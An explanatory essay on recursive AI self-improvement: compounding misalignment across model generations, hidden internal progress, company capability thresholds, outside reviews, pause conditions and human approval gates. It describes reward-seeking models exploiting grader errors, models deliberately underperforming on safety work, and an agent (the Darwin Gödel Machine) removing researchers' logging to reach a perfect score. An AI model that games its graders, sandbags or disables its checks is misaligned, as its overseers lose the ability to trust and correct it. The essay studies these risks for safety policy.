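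Trying to do what the user wants also works in many environments, so variety alone does not favour reward-seeking over honest effort. But where graders make mistakes, a reward-seeker can score higher than a model that does the job properly. Anthropic already trains on thousands of environments, and if AI systems build more and more of them, many graders could share the same mistakes.

Whether a flaw grows over several generations depends on how much of it developers remove each time. Suppose a model behaves badly in 1% of its research tasks, and this would become 1.5 times as common with each generation if developers removed none of it. After five generations the rate would be 7.6%. If developers removed half the problem in every generation, the rate would instead fall to about 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could become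 more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control of the models.

A self-improvement loop could cause a catastrophe if it produced a system with harmful aims, enough ability to act on them and access to important computers. Partial automation is enough to pass a flaw from one generation to the next. A closed loop makes the flaw more likely to grow over many generations, because fewer people would be able to notice it.

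Current evidence is only somewhat reassuring. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of their training or the company's safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument based on limited ability weakens with each more capable model, and a self-improvement loop would produce such models faster.

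### Progress that outsiders can't see

Companies use new models internally before they release them, so the public and governments may be responding to weaker AI than the systems doing the research. Suppose a company releases each model three months after its staff start using it. If a new generation takes a year to develop, outsiders are a quarter of a generation behind, but if it takes a month, they are three generations behind.

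The danger is that a few people inside a company could make a disastrous decision that others would have prevented. For example, they might decide that signs of misalignment in a model are minor and let it build the next one. Outside experts might disagree, but they would learn about the model only after its successor was at work. Brinsa argues that once a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen before the model is publicly disclosed.

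Internal use may be more dangerous than external use, even without secrecy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. This makes sense because a model inside the company can work on code, experiments and training that customers never touch.

When METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration, it told readers that the redactions meant they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this problem but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, according to Brinsa.

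That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, which could spread the acceleration that worries people, but a weaker one against showing it to a government in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Delaying a release can even widen the gap. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This protects the public from misuse of those models, but a pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from using new models in its own research. If that research continues, outsiders fall further behind.

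### A lead that nobody can challenge

A small lead can grow quickly if only one company's research accelerates. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B. If A doubles its pace for a year and B does not, A will end the year 15 months ahead, measured at the old pace.

Such a lead becomes dangerous when an organisation can use it to gain power over others. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and warns that someone could use this productivity to watch whole populations or to manipulate people on a scale that no human team could match. A government could do the same if it controlled the leading company. An organisation that needs so few people also has fewer employees who might refuse to take part.

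Partial automation can create a lead, but probably not a decisive one. Rivals can usually buy or build similar tools, and in the example A's lead stops growing once B also doubles its pace. A's pace would probably have to keep rising faster than B could copy its methods for the lead to become permanent. A would also need enough compute to turn better algorithms into useful work.

The fear of falling behind can do harm much sooner. If companies believe that the first to close the loop will win everything, they have a reason to shorten their tests, even if no decisive lead is possible.

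### Could automated research make AI safer?

AI that speeds up research could also speed up safety work. In Anthropic's experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents did far better than two human researchers. This problem is central to a self-improvement loop because people and older models may have to supervise more capable systems. Anthropic also suggests that well-aligned models with good research judgement could find solutions that people have not, or be wise enough to stop development if they couldn't find any.

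The experiment shows that AI can make rapid progress on a safety problem that has a clear score. But the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and many safety questions have no such score. For example, nobody can directly measure whether a model would behave well in a situation that has never happened.

People also have to trust the AI that does the safety research. A model with bad aims might deliberately do this work slightly worse than it could, and Anthropic's risk report lists widespread underperformance of this kind as a threat. The company also had Claude review its assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review can catch errors in the argument, but it is weak evidence about whether models like Claude are trustworthy.

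Even if AI accelerated capability and safety research equally, safety could fall behind. Suppose a dangerous ability is four years of research away, and the safeguards against it need three years of research and a year of observing models in use. Both would be ready at the same time. If AI makes research four times as fast, the ability arrives in one year. The safeguards need nine months of research plus the same year of observation, so they arrive nine months after the ability.

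A company could avoid this by shifting some of its AI labour and compute from making models more capable to safety. The counter-case is therefore strongest for a company willing to slow down somewhat.

### What the companies' thresholds require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for AI models' ability to do AI research and said what they would do if a model reached them. The table compares the 2025 versions of their policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

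| Policy | Trigger | Required or recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher | Stronger security for the weights, and an argument that the company has reduced the risk from misaligned aims to an acceptable level |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI can dramatically accelerate the growth of effective training compute | At minimum, security that can stop a state from stealing the weights |
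| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical": AI research is fully automated, or generational improvements take a fifth of the time they took in 2024 for several months | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |

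A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's requirement matters because it applies to internal use, where a self-improvement loop would run.

The triggers measure different things. One team whose work was easy to check might be enough to reach Google DeepMind's threshold, even if the rest of the company still depended on people. OpenAI's "Critical" speed is a fivefold acceleration. Anthropic's threshold has changed since 2025, and one way to reach it now is for AI-assisted research to double the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. A company that doubled its pace could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's.

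The policies also leave a lot to the companies' judgement. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a voluntary framework, and it put three new versions into effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Revising a policy is sensible when the technology changes so quickly. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a company to change its threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to respond to an obviously risky model even if it hasn't technically crossed. If both predictions are right, a company's response depends mainly on how risky it already believes the model is, rather than on whether the model crossed the threshold.

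### Did Anthropic cross its threshold?

Anthropic probably reached its threshold in 2026, but exactly when is unclear. In a review published on November 5, METR found it plausible that the company's July 15 models had already crossed this line, which METR calls an early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

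Anthropic's official position changed within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on November 10, it said it had done so. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

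A day before that filing, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

Using expected progress is a good idea because a warning that comes after the acceleration gives people less time to prepare. But outsiders can't easily check a company's forecast, particularly when much of the evidence is secret.

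Crossing the threshold did not mean that a catastrophe was close. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. An early warning should come while the risk is still low, but it is useful only if the company does something different afterwards. The pause in general releases came 20 days after the November filing. Its stated purpose was to let safety measures keep up with development, and the threshold should warn when they are falling behind.

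### Outside reviews, proposals and law

Independent reviewers have caught some weaknesses, but they work on terms the companies set. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of misalignment risk or redacted any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company made no redactions and that they did not change any conclusions. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's text for the evaluation of Mythos 5.1, although METR approved the final version. Anthropic did redact much of the evidence in the assessment of acceleration. It deserves credit for allowing these reviews, but a less cooperative company could refuse them.

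Reviews also matter because safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The gap lasted eleven months and affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. If each new generation of models took three months, a gap that long would span almost four generations.

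Governments have mostly intervened before public release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in 2026 because the US government wanted time to assess the model's abilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over cybersecurity concerns. Checks at this stage can reduce misuse by customers, but they come too late to prevent anything the model has already done inside the company.

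California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in 2025, applies to developers' internal use of frontier models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of these assessments, normally every three months.

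The law requires disclosure but not permission, so a company can tell the state about a risk and continue. It also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with less, so the law as enacted could fail to cover some of the most important models.

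AISI published its primer partly to explain what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of automated AI research. One useful piece of evidence would be the date when most of a company's employees got access to each new model. Brinsa calls this one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Companies could probably share it without helping their rivals, since it reveals little about how a model works. Regular figures for the share of research that AI leads, like the 26% Anthropic published, would also help.

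The Institute for Security and Technology says there is broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a serious security risk, but none on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Its project aims to work out thresholds for these responses with developers and government bodies, and to decide who should respond when a system crosses one.

The institute expects RSI to emerge through many small improvements in models and the tools around them, not through a single breakthrough, which would make true RSI hard to distinguish from routine AI development. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson therefore examines how to tell them apart and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations seems more promising than looking at models alone, because the same model is more dangerous if it can change training code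 and start large runs than if it can only suggest edits to an engineer.

### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

If these safeguards prove too weak, developers could slow down or stop. Anthropic thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good, because society and safety research would have more time to adapt. But if only the cautious developers slowed down, the least cautious could catch up and leave everyone less safe. A meaningful pause would therefore have to meet these conditions:

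- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so. This expectation is not a binding commitment, and the systems for verification do not yet exist.

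Verification is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The chips used for training also have many other uses, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement on missiles, as evidence that rivals can verify such limits. But it notes that such agreements took decades to build, and it does not think AI developers have that long.

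A pause would also have to cover more than large training runs. If developers stopped those but kept using AI to run small experiments, they could keep finding better algorithms throughout the pause. They might then make several years' worth of progress in their first large run afterward. Inspectors would therefore need to know how a company uses its chips as well as how many it has.

One company could pause immediately without any of these arrangements. Anthropic says this would accomplish much less, since it would mainly change which company was ahead. That is probably true when the competitors are evenly matched. But a company that found clear signs of dangerous aims in its own model would have a strong reason to stop using it, whatever its rivals did.

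### Which human gates are worth keeping?

When people can't review everything, a company should still require human approval where a mistake would be hard to undo or would weaken later checks. If its reviewers have a total of 200 hours a week, they could spend 72 seconds on each of 10,000 code changes or ten hours on each of the 20 most important decisions.

Giving a new model internal access is one of those decisions, because a flawed model could then start to influence its successor. Anthropic already has a review process for this step. Starting a full-size training run is another, because it determines what the next model will learn. People should also approve any large increase in what an agent may do without supervision, such as permission to start training runs or use a much bigger share of the compute.

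A busy company might most easily overlook the gate on changes to the checks themselves. These checks include graders, safety tests, monitoring software and the rules for who can approve what. Such a change may be only a few lines long and look routine, but if it weakens a safety test, every later model may pass more easily. The Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the researchers' logging, which shows that an agent doesn't need harmful aims to damage a check.

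For ordinary code, AI reviewers and random inspections can replace most human approval. If 1% of 10,000 changes have a serious fault, a random sample of 500 will contain about five. By inspecting the sample, the company can estimate roughly how common the faults are and whether its AI reviewers are missing more of them than before, though this won't stop the other 95 faulty changes. Inspectors should not rely on the AI reviewer that approved the changes, or they may repeat its mistakes.

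The pressure to remove even the important gates will grow as development speeds up. A one-week review that barely slows a 26-week generation takes up a quarter of a four-week one. A company that skipped the review could then develop models a third faster, just when each new model was likely to differ most from the models its staff understood. A company that wants to keep the gate should therefore decide in advance how long a review may take, what evidence reviewers need, and who can refuse to let the model start work.
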